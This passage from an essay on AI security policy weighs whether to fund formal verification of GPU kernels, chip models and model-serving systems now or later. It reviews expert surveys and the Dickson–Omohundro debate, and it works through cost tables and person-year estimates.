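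O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The specialists judged tractability by the progress they expected from an investment of $10 million over two years. They ranked practical work on evaluating AI systems above theory, and considered some security work important but unlikely to make much progress on that budget.

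Such ratings can become outdated quickly. At $200 each, 50,000 proofs of small GPU kernels would now cost $10 million, whereas nobody could have bought them at any price in May 2025. Spending the same amount would not get Nvidia to document its chips or settle how much two users of a server should be allowed to learn about each other.

Several people want to go much further. The letter about ARIA's call compares the hoped-for work with the worldwide effort to fix computer programs before the year 2000. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, want mathematical verification to become a national mission. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* predicts that AI could make verification widespread in "years not decades" and shift the advantage in cybersecurity strongly towards defenders.

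The comparison with the year 2000 problem is only partly apt. That problem had a fixed date and a simple specification, that programs should handle the new year correctly. AI infrastructure has neither, although its owners can specify the chokepoints. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious and predicts that better AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

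Most of these proposals are about society's software in general. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, for example, focuses on industrial control systems and on small banks and hospitals, whose software may not be protected without outside help. Frontier AI developers have more money than any of these funders and a strong interest in protecting their own weights. A charity that verified one developer's GPU kernel would mostly save that developer a small expense. It could do more good by paying for things every developer could use but none has much reason to buy for the others, such as shared definitions, models of chips and independent checkers.

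### Dickson's doubts and Omohundro's reply

Scepticism about formal verification can also be a reason never to fund it. In 2024, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that advances in AI were unlikely to help much before it was too late. If that were true, a funder would gain little from either starting early or waiting for cheaper proofs.

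Omohundro replied that it was valuable to understand why so few people had adopted formal methods, but that both the need for them and the technology might soon change. He agreed that the move to provably safe systems would be very hard and might lead to deaths. But he saw a chance to solve the problems before they became critical, and he expected AI to produce systems with verified safety properties quickly and cheaply.

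The results of 2026 strongly support Omohundro on software. AI has verified existing machine code at a scale that no human team had attempted. Dickson's point about the physical world still applies to hardware, because a proof depends on a model of the chip, and the real chip may behave differently from the model.

If Omohundro was right that proofs would become cheap, however, there was little reason to hurry to produce them. He asked people to prepare for them, mainly by designing software and hardware that AI could later verify. His position is close to a compromise between spending now and spending later.

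### Paying for the lasting parts first

The compromise is to pay now for work that will last or takes a long time, and to leave most proofs about particular code until shortly before that code goes into use.

| What to pay for | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications of stable operations and boundaries | Now | They outlast many rewrites, and people need time to agree on them |
| Proofs of chokepoints, such as upload limiters | Now | They protect against attacks and don't depend on the model |
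| Models of a chip's instructions and arithmetic | As soon as the chip is available | They are useful for only about two years |
| Shared definitions and proof libraries | Now | Switching gets harder as people write more proofs |
| Special tools for today's AI agents | Now, but only cheap ones | Better AI may soon replace them |
| Proofs of GPU kernels | After the first burst of optimization | They are cheap, and early versions don't last |
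| A proof of a complete serving system | Specification now, most of the proof later | The proof is large and should get cheaper |

The earlier example of a 20 person-year project shows why the order of the work matters. Suppose half of the effort goes into a specification and other work that will take just as much effort later, and that this half takes a year and has to come first. If the company starts today, the proof will take 5 person-years instead of 10 by the time the team is ready to write it, for a total of 15. If the company waits a year before starting, the proof will take 2.5 person-years, for a total of 12.5.

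Waiting a year therefore saves 2.5 person-years of work and, at 10% a year, about 1.25 in interest, but the company loses a year of protection. Leaving upkeep aside, waiting is worthwhile only if that year of protection is worth less than about 3.75 person-years. If the company could do all the work at once, waiting a year would reduce the total from 20 person-years to 15, and the limit would be about 6.5. A company that starts with the specification gets much of the benefit of cheaper proofs without delaying the whole project.

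The weakness of this plan is that people rarely find all the mistakes in a specification until they try to use it, as Amazon learned when it tested its engine on live traffic. A funder who buys only specifications this year may discover next year that some are vacuous or impossible to prove anything useful about. The early budget should therefore include a few proofs of real components, chosen to test the specifications and the chip models. It doesn't matter much if the components are soon obsolete.

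The other danger is that the company never makes the second payment. It can promise to write the proof when proofs get cheaper, then keep putting it off because they will be cheaper still the next year. Setting a date or price in advance would help. For example, the company could decide to start once a proof of a certain size takes less than 5 person-years, or after 18 months at the latest. ARIA has such a deadline because its programme ends in 2027.

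### What would change each side's mind

Both sides can accept almost everything above and still disagree about a few facts, each of which would favour one side or the other.

| Question | Evidence for waiting | Evidence for starting now |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are proofs getting cheaper? | The same proof takes half as much work or less after a year | Costs level off |
| How well do proofs survive changes? | Small edits to large systems still lead to months of repair | AI repairs most proofs before engineers have reviewed the change |
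| Is testing enough? | Attackers get in mainly through people and configuration errors | Attackers keep finding faults in well-tested code that a proof would have excluded |
| How long does the rest of the work take? | Companies go from a specification to a trusted release in weeks | The comparison with live systems still takes years |
| How soon will someone try to steal a leading model? | Serious attempts remain rare | Someone steals a model's weights through a software fault |

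A funder could answer the first two questions cheaply for small GPU kernels. LARK's developers set spending limits totaling $900 when they had Opus 5.5 verify five combined operations. Someone could repeat those five proofs with every major new model, make the same set of code changes each time, and publish what the proofs and repairs cost. A dozen rounds of new proofs would cost at most $10,800, about as much as a little over a week of an engineer's time, and repairs would be extra. The same experiment on serving software can't start until someone finishes a first proof.
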